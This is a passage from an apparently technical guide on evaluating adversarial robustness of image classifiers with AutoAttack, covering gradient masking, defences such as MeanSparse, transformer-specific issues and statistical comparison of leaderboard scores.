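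Gradients can also vanish inside the network, where changing the loss doesn't help. Spiking neural networks send all-or-nothing pulses, and the true derivative of a pulse is zero almost everywhere, so attackers use the gradient of a smooth substitute. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks* analyses how this substitute gradient also vanishes, and adapts the substitute's shape to the inputs during the attack. Attacks then succeed far more often, which suggests that earlier tests significantly overestimated these networks' robustness.

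Rounding and other step functions block the gradient altogether, so APGD and FAB break few images, while Square Attack may break many. But on large images Square Attack can run out of queries before it finds an adversarial example, and the log then looks like that of a truly robust model.

If a model's outputs are random, its clean accuracy changes from run to run. On such a model, each attack in the sequence tends to cause a few more misclassifications, partly because each new pass is another chance for an error. When the evaluator reruns the model on the adversarial images AutoAttack returns, it classifies some of them correctly.

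If a defence runs an optimisation loop during prediction, the software may fail to pass gradients through the loop or return only the last step's gradient. The log then looks like that of a model with blocked gradients, and each attack takes much longer than expected for a network of that size.

If a designer keeps the version of a defence with the highest AutoAttack accuracy, that version may simply be the one on which AutoAttack's searches fail at their fixed settings. The defence may show no sign of this, and only a longer or different attack can reveal it.

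### The automatic warnings

In September 2021 Croce and Hein added automatic checks to the AutoAttack code. They print a warning when they detect one of these conditions:

| Warning | Condition that triggers it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised defence | Repeated passes over the same images give different outputs | Use the "rand" version and repeat the final test |
| Probabilities instead of logits | All outputs lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1 for each image | Remove the final softmax |
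| Zero gradients | The gradient with respect to the pixels is exactly zero for at least one image | Find the blocked step and attack around it |
| Optimisation during prediction | The model computes gradients of its own while classifying | Design an adaptive attack |
| Success of Square Attack | Square Attack clearly lowers the accuracy that the other attacks left | Run it longer and more often, then design an adaptive attack |

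AutoAttack's checks catch only clear cases. For example, the zero-gradient warning misses gradients that are misleading but not exactly zero. Croce and colleagues especially welcome adaptive evaluations of models that AutoAttack flags.

### Why success by Square Attack is suspicious

A gradient gives the attacker a direction for every pixel value at once, while Square Attack has to search by trial and error without gradients. If the gradients are informative, Square Attack should break almost none of the images that survived the other three attacks. If it breaks many of them, the gradients most likely pointed the earlier attacks in the wrong direction.

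*Less is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) measured how much each attack adds on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255. The table shows the accuracy left after each stage, in percent, calculated from the paper's success rates. The last model is a ResNet-18 with the activation function of Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, which keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero.

| Model | APGD-CE | then targeted APGD-DLR | then FAB | then Square Attack |
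|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 71.4 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| PreActResNet-18 | 61.2 | 58.6 | 58.6 | 58.6 |
| XCiT-L12 | 60.0 | 58.1 | 58.0 | 58.0 |
| ResNet-18, largest values only | 34.4 | 23.3 | 23.3 | 13.7 |

Square Attack broke none of the 580 images that XCiT-L12 still classified correctly, but it broke 96 of the last model's 233. The last model's remaining accuracy of 13.7% isn't trustworthy either, because Square Attack is a weak search. If one run finds that many errors, further runs will probably find more, as they did when Croce and colleagues ran it 30 times on this type of defence.

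Melis and colleagues recommend using only the two APGD attacks for standard robust models and keeping the full ensemble for suspected gradient masking. This would save a lot of time, since Square Attack took almost half of the running time on XCiT-L12. But Square Attack's result is one of the main reasons to suspect masking. For a new defence, running it on a random sample of the images that survive APGD would keep this check in a fraction of the time.

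### MeanSparse

MeanSparse, a method that Amini and colleagues proposed in 2024, modifies a network after adversarial training. It adds an operator to the network's activation functions that removes small variations in the features, the values passed from layer to layer. For a feature $a$ with mean $\mu$ and a threshold $T$,

$$\mathrm{MeanSparse}(a) = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a-\mu| \le T \\ a & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

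MeanSparse is based on the idea that small variations around a feature's mean matter little for recognising the image but give an attacker many places to hide a perturbation. Clean accuracy hardly changes. In the Model Zoo of Croce and colleagues, it is 93.27% for the CIFAR-10 network RaWideResNet-70-16 and 93.24% for its MeanSparse version.

The original claim was that the modification raised AutoAttack accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but the Model Zoo now lists both modified models below their base models.

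| Base model | Base model's score | MeanSparse, original claim | MeanSparse, Model Zoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| Swin-L, ImageNet | 59.56 | 59.64 | 58.92 |

The claimed gain for Swin-L amounted to only four of the 5,000 ImageNet images. A third MeanSparse model, based on the CIFAR-10 network WideResNet-94-16, scores 73.10% in the Model Zoo, compared with 73.71% for its base.

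The Model Zoo lists the lowest known robust accuracy for a model, which can come from an attack other than AutoAttack. Its table doesn't show which attack produced the MeanSparse figures, but the formula suggests how an attack could lower them.

Suppose a feature has a mean of 2.0, a threshold of 0.3 and a current value of 2.1. The operator outputs the mean, 2.0, because the value is within 0.3 of it. If the attacker raises the feature to 2.2, the output is still 2.0, so the gradient through this feature is zero. At 2.35 the output jumps to 2.35. The attacker can cause that jump, but a gradient computed at 2.1 doesn't reflect it. Features outside the threshold still pass their gradients on, so the gradient at the pixels is incomplete but nonzero, and the zero-gradient warning isn't triggered.

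An adaptive attack can run the real operator in the forward pass and treat it as returning $a$ unchanged in the backward pass. The derivative is then 1 everywhere instead of 0 inside the threshold, so the attack can push features up to the threshold and past it. An attack still succeeds only if the real model misclassifies the image, so the substitute can't create false successes.

The MeanSparse operator may still make attacks somewhat harder, because an attacker has to push a feature past its threshold to have any effect through it. The lower scores don't show whether MeanSparse makes a network slightly more or slightly less robust, since a fair comparison would require attacking the base model just as hard. But they do remove the evidence for the claimed gain, because the correction on RaWideResNet-70-16 is 3.14 points, three times as large as the gain.

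### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

*Ensemble everything everywhere*, by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, proposes a more elaborate defence that gives one network the image at several resolutions and combines predictions from its intermediate layers. AutoAttack's first two attacks cause most of the drop in accuracy, which is the normal pattern and gives no sign of gradient masking.

Another group published an adaptive attack on the defence in 2024, but according to *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, the attack code mistakenly allowed perturbations as large as 160/255, twenty times the intended limit of 8/255. Perturbations that large can turn any image uniform grey, so low accuracy under those conditions is not evidence about robustness at 8/255. The note reports that the defence kept "non-trivial robustness" when the attack stayed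 within the limit.

The defence's AutoAttack score and the unbounded attack are therefore both weak evidence about whether it is robust. A valid test needs an adaptive attack that stays within the perturbation budget, confirmed by checking the largest perturbation as in AutoAttack's log.

### Random defences

A random classifier needs a different kind of test because a single error proves little. Suppose it mislabels a particular altered image in 10% of passes. If an attack makes 100 passes near that image, the chance of at least one error is $1 - 0.9^{100}$, or more than 99.99%. The attack will almost certainly keep the image, even though the next pass has a 90% chance of giving the correct label. Another image within the budget may fool the model in 90% of passes, but a search that only checks for an error doesn't favor that image over the first.

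The resulting score can be wrong in either direction. Testing the kept image once will usually make the defence look robust, although a much better adversarial example may exist. Counting every error seen during the search makes it look weaker than it is for a user who classifies each image once. A better measure is the average probability of a correct label on the adversarial images $x'_i$:

$$\text{expected accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Pr\big[\hat{y}(x'_i) = y_i\big]$$

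The attack should choose each $x'_i$ to make this probability as low as possible, and the evaluator should estimate it from many fresh passes. With 100 passes, the standard error for an image that fools the model 10% of the time is 3 percentage points.

In 2025 researchers raised this objection against tests of diffusion purification, a defence that adds noise to an image and then removes it with an image-generating model before classification. Most earlier tests purified each final adversarial image only once. The earlier software also computed gradients through the long purification process incorrectly. With correct gradients, AutoAttack was much stronger than the attacks in earlier work, even when each image was still purified only once, so some of the apparent robustness had come from faulty attack code.

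### What is particular to transformers

The problems of random defences don't apply to an ordinary vision transformer, but attention could mask gradients in a different way. Attention turns a list of scores $s_j$ into weights $a_j$ with a softmax, and the weights respond to the scores as follows:

$$\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial s_j} = a_i\big(\mathbf{1}[i=j] - a_j\big)$$

If two patches have equal attention scores, each gets a weight of 0.5, and the derivative of each weight with respect to its own score is 0.25. If one score is 10 higher than the other, the derivative falls to about 0.000045, more than 5,000 times smaller. An attacker who relies on gradients would then get almost no indication that shifting attention to the other patch could change the prediction.

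Saturated attention doesn't block the gradient completely. Attention outputs a weighted sum of values computed from the patches, and gradients still flow through those values. They also flow through the residual connection that carries each block's input around the attention step. Saturated attention can therefore hide some ways of attacking the model but not others. Running the attack in 16-bit precision can make the problem worse by rounding small attention weights to zero.

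The results for XCiT-L12 show no sign of gradient masking, since Square Attack found no adversarial examples that the gradient-based attacks had missed. But XCiT's attention works between channels instead of patches, so this is only indirect evidence about ViT.

*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) provides more direct evidence by testing whether adversarial examples made on one ImageNet model also fool another. Accuracy on the transferred images was 11.95% when both models were adversarially trained ViTs and 9.02% when both were adversarially trained convolutional networks. Useless ViT gradients could hardly have produced images that fool a second ViT this often. However, the perturbation budget was 16/255, four times the usual one for ImageNet, so these accuracies are not comparable with AutoAttack scores, and gradient masking could still matter more at smaller budgets.

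Awad and colleagues used momentum integrated gradients, an attack that transfers well between convolutional networks and transformers. At each iteration it averages gradients over 20 versions of the image, from nearly black to full brightness, and adds momentum. Averaging could help when the gradient at the full-brightness image is uninformative. But good transfer at 16/255 doesn't show that the attack would lower a transformer's AutoAttack score at 4/255.

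Running an attention-specific attack on the images that survived AutoAttack, with the same ε, can test whether the score is too high. On XCiT-L12, breaking six of the 580 surviving images would lower the score by 0.6 points. The attack would also have to respect the threat model. Replacing whole patches can be very effective against a transformer, but a small ℓ∞ budget doesn't allow such changes.

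### How much stronger attacks lower ordinary scores

AutoAE, the automatically built attack ensemble by Liu and colleagues, gives an idea of how much AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of ordinary models. On the ten highest-ranked CIFAR-10 models in their ℓ∞ comparison, accuracy under AutoAE was 0.01 to 0.09 percentage points lower than under AutoAttack. The average difference was just under 0.05 points, or five images in 10,000. The difference can be much larger for defences that interfere with gradients.

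| Model | AutoAttack (%) | Stronger evaluation (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten leading CIFAR-10 models, average | 62.92 | 62.87 | 0.05 |
| MeanSparse Swin-L, ImageNet | 59.64 | 58.92 | 0.72 |
| MeanSparse RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 72.08 | 68.94 | 3.14 |
| Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, CIFAR-10 | 18.50 | 7.40 | 11.10 |

The drop for the CIFAR-10 MeanSparse model is more than 60 times the average for the ordinary models, which is hard to explain without gradient masking. The ImageNet MeanSparse model's drop of 0.72 points is less clear evidence of masking, because AutoAE also lowered the scores of ordinary ImageNet models by 0.18 to 1.44 points. Part of the drop may come from AutoAttack's limit of nine target classes.

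The comparison by Liu and colleagues predates the leaderboard's XCiT models, so its figures for ordinary models are only a rough guide for transformers.

### Judging robustness by gradient structure

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, propose a measure that doesn't involve an attack at all. They start from the observation that the gradients of robust models tend to follow the shapes in an image, while those of weaker models look more scattered. Their measure, structural gradient alignment (SGA), compares the edges in an image with the edges in its gradient:

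1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image once, using the model's own prediction as the label if the true label is unknown.
2. Replace each gradient value by its sign, optionally dropping the smallest values, and merge the colour channels.
3. Smooth both the image and the gradient map, find the edges in each, and mark the pixels with the strongest edges.
4. Measure how well the two sets of marked pixels overlap, and average the result over about ten images.

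One of their overlap measures is the Dice similarity. For sets of marked pixels $A$ and $B$ it is

$$\mathrm{Dice}(A,B) = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

If each map has 2,500 marked pixels and 1,000 of them coincide, the similarity is 2,000/5,000 = 0.4.

The images can come from outside the task the model was trained for. Wang and colleagues used photographs of faces and places to rank 14 ImageNet classifiers and compared the order with the models' AutoAttack scores. The version that needs no known scores ordered about 90% of the pairs correctly with faces and 89% with places. Ranking all 14 models took 18 seconds on one H100 GPU, while AutoAttack took about 5.4 hours to test one MeanSparse Swin-L on 1,000 images.

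The layout of the gradient matters. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the gradient values to random positions, agreement with attack-based rankings, averaged over all their groups of models, fell from 84% to 62%. But ordinary PGD with 50 steps agreed with AutoAttack on 88 of the 91 pairs, whereas SGA disagreed on about ten. PGD takes more compute and needs labelled test images, but it can give a better ranking when those images are available.

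SGA also works less well on some transformers. With settings chosen separately for each architecture, it always ordered the ResNet, ConvNeXt and Swin classifiers correctly. It ordered the two ViT classifiers correctly in 78% to 89% of the tests, depending on the images, and ordered 87% to 94% of the pairs correctly for the three XCiT models. These groups are tiny, but the ViT and XCiT gradients also looked more fragmented, in pieces that follow the patches. In a separate group of seven vision-language models, PGD ranked one ViT-L/14 first, while SGA usually ranked it fifth. PGD may overestimate this model's robustness, or SGA may handle ViT gradients poorly, and the results don't show which.

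A more basic problem for detecting gradient masking is that Wang and colleagues judge SGA by its agreement with PGD and AutoAttack, so high agreement can't show that SGA is right where those attacks are wrong. SGA could still be useful as a second signal. If a model's gradients are exactly zero, the gradient map has no edges and the Dice similarity is zero, so the model gets the lowest possible SGA score, but AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks would make it look highly robust. Partial masking, as in MeanSparse, wouldn't produce such an obvious disagreement. Wang and colleagues present SGA as a first screening step that doesn't replace attacks or certification.

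### Checks in order of cost

The following checks are in order of increasing effort. An ordinary adversarially trained transformer may need only the first two, while a defence with a new component should go through all four.

1. **Read the log.** Once the output passes the basic checks, look for automatic warnings, a large gap between the two APGD attacks, and any clear success by Square Attack. A short extra run of APGD-CE at ε = 0.5 is also informative. At that budget an attacker can turn every image the same grey, so a working attack should be able to bring accuracy down to 10% or less on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% or less on ImageNet. If accuracy stays well above that, the search is failing.

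2. **Run more restarts on the survivors.** Restarts should change very little on an ordinary model. Five more runs of Square Attack on 200 surviving images take 5 million forward passes, or about 2.3 hours at 600 passes a second. If none of the 200 images breaks, one can be 95% confident that these runs would break fewer than about 1.5% of all survivors. For a model with 60% robust accuracy, that is 0.9 points. If accuracy keeps falling with each restart, the search hasn't converged and the current score is too high.

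3. **Transfer attacks from the base model.** If the defence modifies an existing network, as MeanSparse does, the unmodified network still has intact gradients and shares nearly all its weights. Attack that network first, then feed the resulting images to the defended model. APGD-CE is better suited to this than FAB, because FAB stops close to the base model's decision boundary and the defended model's boundary may lie slightly further away. If no base model exists, another adversarially trained model is the best substitute. In the tests by Awad and colleagues, adversarially trained targets kept 13.16% accuracy on images made with adversarially trained models, but 48.09% on images made with ordinary ones. Any image that breaks only under transfer is strong evidence of masking, because an attacker with full access to the defended model should do at least as well.

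4. **Design an adaptive attack.** Identify the part of the model that interferes with the search and build the attack around it. For a step function, use a smooth substitute in the backward pass. For random outputs, average over many passes, and for an optimisation loop, compute gradients through all of its steps. Test the final images on the original defence, within the original ε, and count an image as robust only if it survives both AutoAttack and the new attack. This takes expert time as well as compute. At the speed Wang and colleagues measured, even one AutoAttack run on the MeanSparse Swin-L would take about 27 hours for all 5,000 ImageNet images, and an adaptive attack usually needs several attempts, so it makes sense to develop it on a few hundred images first.

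## Reporting scores and comparing two models

If two models have different AutoAttack scores, one may be more robust, or the evaluations may have used different images, budgets or attacks. Readers can tell which only if the authors describe the evaluation in enough detail. Even when the evaluations match, a small lead can be due to chance.

### What a complete report contains

The table lists what to report, with entries for an invented ImageNet transformer.

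| Item | Example entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 72.40% | A gain in robustness may have cost clean accuracy |
| AutoAttack accuracy | 45.10% | It is the main result |
| Threat model | ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | Scores under other norms or budgets aren't comparable |
| AutoAttack version | standard, with the code release | Other versions run different attacks |
| Test images | RobustBench's 5,000 validation images | Their number sets the margin of error |
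| Resolution | resize to 256, crop to 224×224, then attack | It determines what the attacker can change |
| Other training data | pre-training on ImageNet-21k, no generated images | Extra data can matter more than the method |
| Model size | 87 million parameters, 17.6 billion operations per pass, one pass per image | Larger models are often more robust |
| Training compute | 100 epochs, 3-step attacks, 8 GPUs for 5 days | Longer training can explain a lead |
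| Choice of model | last checkpoint, one training run | Picking the best of several runs inflates the score |

The entry on other training data should name the data and give the amount. Croce and colleagues record additional data for each RobustBench model only as true or false. That can't distinguish the 50 million generated images that Wu and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 from the ImageNet pre-training that Mo and colleagues used. The pre-training raised the AutoAttack accuracy of Mo and colleagues' ViT by about 16 points on average.

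Parameter counts alone can be misleading. The ViT-B/2 of Wu and colleagues has a third as many parameters as WideResNet-70-16 but needs 56% as much computation per image (21.85 billion operations against 38.81 billion). Training compute can differ far more. Their best CIFAR-10 model, a ViT-L/2 with 74.97% AutoAttack accuracy, needed about 16 times as much training time as the ViT-B/2 with 71.31%, because it trained for five times as many epochs and each step took over three times as long on the same hardware.

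### Reported, AutoAttack and best-known accuracy

One model can have three different robust accuracies even on the same test images:

- **Reported accuracy** is the figure in the original paper, under whatever attack its authors chose.
- **AutoAttack accuracy** comes from running the standard version.
- **Best-known accuracy** is the lowest figure from any valid attack so far, and RobustBench ranks models by it.

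Croce and colleagues list a reported accuracy of 58% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 53.42% for a WideResNet-34-20 by Rice and colleagues. Comparing a new model's AutoAttack score with the 58% would be unfair to the new model.

Comparing a new model's AutoAttack accuracy with an older model's best-known accuracy can be unfair to the older model. The MeanSparse version of RaWideResNet-70-16 had a claimed AutoAttack accuracy of 72.08%, but its best-known accuracy is 68.94%. A new model with 70% under AutoAttack would appear more robust if compared with the 68.94%, even though it has the lower AutoAttack accuracy and nobody has yet attacked it as hard. A fair comparison uses AutoAttack accuracy for both models and reports any stronger evaluation separately.

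### How much a score depends on the test images

Another set of similar images would give a slightly different score. If the test images are a random sample, the standard error measures the typical size of that difference. Each image counts as 1 if it survives and 0 if it doesn't. With a score of $p$, written as a fraction, and $n$ images,

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a score of 60% on 5,000 images, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 5000} = 0.0069$, or 0.7 percentage points. About 95% of samples of this size would give a score within two standard errors, or about 1.4 points, of the long-run value.

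If two models were tested on separate samples, the standard error of their difference would be

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{difference}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2}$$

The last column below gives the lead that a model would then need to pass the usual 5% significance test, for scores near 60%.

| Test images | Standard error (points) | Lead needed (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 4.3 | 12.0 |
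| 500 | 2.2 | 6.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| 5,000 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

The two highest ImageNet entries in the Model Zoo of Croce and colleagues are both Swin-L transformers. Xu and colleagues trained one with their method MIMIR, and it has an AutoAttack accuracy of 59.68%. The other, from *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), has 59.56%. The difference of 0.12 points is six images out of 5,000, or about an eighth of its standard error.

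On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues compare their ViT-B/2, at 71.31%, with a WideResNet-70-16, at 70.69%. The lead is 0.62 points, or 62 images out of 10,000. Each score has a standard error of about 0.45 points. If the samples are treated as independent, the difference has a standard error of about 0.64 points, and the lead is too small to rule out chance.

A small sample is enough to detect a large effect. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, set the four largest internal values of a small ViT to zero. Consistency, their term for the share of predictions that stay the same under attack, fell from 39.84% to 21.88%. Both figures are multiples of 1/128, which suggests 128 test images. At that sample size, the 18-point drop is about three standard errors. Consistency also counts wrong predictions that stay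 the same, so it is never lower than accuracy under the same attack and shouldn't appear beside AutoAttack scores.

The standard error doesn't account for adversarial examples that AutoAttack misses. These misses always make the score too high, and testing more images doesn't reduce this bias.

### Paired tests on the same images

RobustBench tests every ImageNet model on the same 5,000 images, so treating two models' scores as independent ignores useful information. A clear, centred object may be easy for both models to classify, and a blurred one hard. If the sample contains many easy images, both scores rise and their difference hardly changes.

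A paired test uses only the images on which the models disagree. Let $b$ be the number on which only model A survives, and $c$ the number on which only model B does. A's lead is $(b-c)/n$. If the models were equally robust, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

would lie between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time. This is McNemar's test.

The counts below are invented. In both cases A has 60.0% and B has 58.8%, but the models disagree more often in the second.

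| Outcome on 5,000 images (invented) | Similar models | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Both survive | 2,850 | 2,400 |
| Only A survives | 150 | 600 |
| Only B survives | 90 | 540 |
| Neither survives | 1,910 | 1,460 |
| Lead of A | 1.2 points | 1.2 points |
| $z$, treating the samples as independent | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| $z$, paired test | 3.9 | 1.8 |

Treating the two scores as independent gives an inconclusive result in both cases. The paired test gives strong evidence for A when the models are similar, because 150 to 90 is a very uneven split of 240 disagreements. When they disagree on 1,140 images, a gap of 60 could still be due to chance.

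The test needs a record of which images each model classifies correctly after the attack. AutoAttack returns the final adversarial images, so the evaluator can run each model on the images made for it and save a true-or-false value for whether each prediction is correct. The evaluator must use the same original images for both models but generate adversarial versions separately for each.

```python
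from scipy.stats import binomtest

# robust_a, robust_b: one True/False value per test image
only_a = int((robust_a & ~robust_b).sum())
only_b = int((robust_b & ~robust_a).sum())
p_value = binomtest(only_a, only_a + only_b, 0.5).pvalue
```

This version calculates the coin-toss probabilities exactly, which is safer than $z$ when there are few disagreements.

The totals alone are almost enough to judge the two Swin-L models. The MIMIR model's six-image lead is significant at the 5% level only if there are no images that the other model alone classified correctly under attack. Even a split of seven images to one would give a p-value of 0.07. Two separately trained networks almost certainly disagree on far more than six of 5,000 images, so their order on the leaderboard doesn't show which is more robust.

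The CIFAR-10 comparison is less clear. A lead of 62 images passes the test if the two models disagree on fewer than about 1,000 of the 10,000 images. If their failures were unrelated, they would disagree on about 4,100. The real number is probably lower, because some images are hard for any model, but it can't be calculated from the published totals. Someone with both sets of weights could count the disagreements by running AutoAttack on each model.

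### Variation between training runs

A paired test can show that one checkpoint is more robust than another, but the same training method might produce a worse checkpoint next time, because the initial weights and the order of the training images are random. Using more test images doesn't reduce this variation. Measuring it requires training each model several times with different random seeds.

Suppose each method has $k$ runs, and $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the standard deviations of their scores. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

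$$\sqrt{\frac{s_A^2 + s_B^2}{k}}$$

With three training runs per model and a standard deviation of 0.4 points for each model, the standard error of the difference in mean AutoAttack accuracy is 0.33 points. Running AutoAttack again with another seed doesn't replace these training runs, because it changes only the attack.

Robust transformers take so much compute to train that many authors report only one run. Mo and colleagues say in their paper's checklist that they report no error bars over random seeds. They tested their two changes to adversarial training together on ten transformers, and AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose for all ten. Three ConViT models gained 15 to 18 points, which is too much to explain by chance. The other seven models gained between 0.6 and 2.4 points.

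If the changes had no effect and each comparison were a coin toss, all seven comparisons would show gains once in 128 times. But the researchers tried four warm-up lengths for each modified model and kept one, and they did not do this for the unmodified model. If they chose the length by the same test score, the best of four equally good runs would beat a single run 80% of the time, and the probability of seven gains would be $0.8^7$, or 21%. Luck could explain gains of this size only if scores also varied by about a point between runs, and checking that would require repeated runs.

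Wu and colleagues' tuning results suggest that random variation was smaller in their setup. They trained ViT-B/2 with four non-zero amounts of label smoothing, which makes the training labels less certain, and the AutoAttack scores ranged only from 70.88% to 71.07%. The random variation was probably about a tenth of a point, unless an effect of the smoothing happened to cancel it.

The choice of the TRADES weight β mattered more. The 71.31% is the best of five scores for β from 2 to 6, and the lowest, 70.69%, equals the score of the WideResNet-70-16, so the lead depends on tuning β. Tuning β is fair in itself, since Wang and colleagues had also tuned it for WideResNets, but choosing the best of several test scores makes a lead look slightly larger than it is.

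### Why one model has several AutoAttack scores

Even with the same threat model and AutoAttack, a model can have different published scores.

| Model, ImageNet at ε = 4/255 | Source | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Engstrom and colleagues | Croce and Hein, 1,000 images | – | 27.6 |
| | Model Zoo | 62.56 | 29.22 |
| ViT-B, modified training | Mo and colleagues | 69.10 | 34.62 |
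| | Model Zoo | 68.38 | 34.40 |
| Swin-B, modified training | Mo and colleagues | 74.36 | 38.61 |
| | Model Zoo | 74.66 | 38.30 |

The choice of images can explain the 1.6-point gap for the ResNet-50. Its score has a standard error of 1.4 points on 1,000 images and 0.6 points on the Model Zoo's 5,000. If the two samples were independent, the gap would be about one standard error of the difference.

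For the ViT-B, clean accuracy differs by 0.72 points and AutoAttack accuracy by 0.22. The attack can't affect clean accuracy, so at least part of the discrepancy must come from the images, the preprocessing, the software or the weights. Comparing clean accuracies is a quick way to check whether two evaluations match. If the clean accuracies differ noticeably, a small difference between the AutoAttack scores isn't worth interpreting.

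Such discrepancies can determine which model holds a record. Mo and colleagues claimed the best ImageNet result at the time because their Swin-B scored 38.61%, 0.47 points above the 38.14% for a WideResNet-50-2 on RobustBench. In the Model Zoo, where both models were tested on the same images, the Swin-B scores 38.30% and leads by only 0.16 points, or eight images. The safest way to avoid this problem is to download the rival model and run the same evaluation on both.

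### When "AutoAttack" means something else

Some columns labelled AutoAttack contain scores from a different attack. Wu and colleagues, for example, put 40-step PGD scores under the heading "AA". Other papers use the name for part of the ensemble. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 31.86% on DTD, a set of texture photographs, under an "AutoAttack ensemble" at ε = 4/255, which it describes as APGD on the cross-entropy and DLR losses. These are two of the four attacks in AutoAttack's standard version, but they also make up its "rand" version. The rand version would suit this defence, which classifies each image from 32 randomly altered copies. The main text doesn't name the version used, so a reader can't tell whether the attack averaged its gradients over the randomness.

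The difference could be large for this defence. When the same researchers increased PGD restarts from one to eight at ε = 1/255, accuracy on DTD fell from 57.6% to 37.8%. Some of that drop may come from momentary errors, since each restart gives a random model another chance to make one. Either way, a score for this model means little unless the attack settings are reported with it.

Leaving out attacks can only keep the score the same or raise it. An image survives the full test if all four attacks fail, and it survives a two-attack test if those two fail. Every survivor of the full test therefore also survives the shorter one, provided that the shared attacks run identically:

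$$\text{accuracy under two attacks} \ge \text{accuracy under all four}$$

The same holds for a shorter Square Attack. With the same seed, a 5,000-query run starts with the same 2,000 queries as a 2,000-query run, so it keeps every success of the shorter run and may add more.

APGD's step-size schedule depends on the length of the run, so a 10-iteration run and a 100-iteration run can follow different paths. The shorter run may occasionally break an image that the longer one misses. Different random starting points have the same effect. Over a whole test set, though, the longer run normally breaks more images.

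A test with 10 iterations per run and 2,000 queries takes about 27% as much compute per surviving image as the full AutoAttack. It is a reasonable development test if the authors label it with those settings. Croce and colleagues do this in their tutorial, where they call a two-attack run a "cheap version" of AutoAttack.

A score from a reduced version of AutoAttack can show that a model is less robust than one tested with the full version, but not that it is more robust. Suppose model A scores 55% under full AutoAttack and model B scores 52% under a reduced version on the same images. B's full score would be 52% or lower, apart from small random differences, so A is ahead. If B instead scored 57% under the reduced version, its full score could be above or below 55%, so comparing the models would require running the full test on B.

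## ImageNet scores and what explains them

Even when two ImageNet scores come from identical tests, one network may score higher because it has a better architecture, more parameters or better training. All three often change at once in papers on robust transformers, so judging an architecture fairly requires comparing it with a network of similar size that the same people trained in the same way.

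Two papers make such comparisons possible. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) trained ViT and ConvNeXt models with one recipe in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) did the same for Swin, ConvNeXt and other models in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*. ConvNeXt is a modernised convolutional network that borrows some of its design from Swin.

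The scores below are for ℓ∞ at ε = 4/255 and come from the Model Zoo of Croce and colleagues as of May 2026. "CS" means that a convolutional stem replaces the usual patch stem.

| Trained by | Model | Parameters (millions) | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mo and colleagues | ViT-B | 87 | 68.38 | 34.40 |
| | Swin-B | 88 | 74.66 | 38.30 |
| Debenedetti and colleagues | XCiT-S12 | 26 | 72.34 | 41.78 |
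| | XCiT-M12 | 46 | 74.04 | 45.24 |
| | XCiT-L12 | 104 | 73.76 | 47.60 |
| Singh and colleagues | ViT-S + CS | 23 | 72.56 | 48.08 |
| | ConvNeXt-T + CS | 29 | 72.72 | 49.46 |
| | ConvNeXt-S + CS | 50 | 74.10 | 52.42 |
| | ViT-B + CS | 87 | 76.30 | 54.66 |
| | ConvNeXt-B + CS | 89 | 75.90 | 56.14 |
| Liu, Dong and colleagues | ConvNeXt-B | 89 | 76.02 | 55.82 |
| | Swin-B | 88 | 76.16 | 56.16 |
| | ConvNeXt-L | 189 | 78.02 | 58.48 |
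| | Swin-L | 187 | 78.92 | 59.56 |
| Xu and colleagues (MIMIR) | Swin-B | 88 | 76.62 | 55.90 |
| | Swin-L | 187 | 78.62 | 59.68 |

Within one training recipe, larger models are more robust. Going from XCiT-S12 to XCiT-L12 adds 5.8 points, and going from Swin-B to Swin-L adds 3.4 points under the recipe of Liu, Dong and colleagues. But better training can outweigh size. The ConvNeXt-T, with 29 million parameters, scores higher than the XCiT-L12, with 104 million.

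Higher scores than those in this table may exist. The Model Zoo's newest ImageNet models date from 2024, and it doesn't include AdvXL, a 2024 project that trained large ViTs on web-scale data. Croce and colleagues also note that they haven't added every leaderboard model and that some authors don't want theirs in the collection. Other published scores are harder to check. Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal reported 53.50% for a ViT-B, but the model wasn't available, so Singh and colleagues could only quote that figure.

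### One architecture, several recipes

The same architecture can have very different scores. To compare the amount of training, Singh and colleagues count passes through the network per training image. An attack with $k$ steps needs $k$ forward and backward passes, and updating the weights needs one more, so

$$\text{passes per image} = \text{epochs} \times (k + 1)$$

For example, Mo and colleagues trained for 10 epochs with five-step attacks, a total of 60 passes. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained their Swin-B for 300 epochs with three-step attacks, a total of 1,200 passes. These totals exclude any normal training before adversarial training.

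| Model | Trained by | Passes per image | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Mo and colleagues | 60 | 34.40 |
| ViT-B | Mao and colleagues | 360 or 1,200 | 43.02 |
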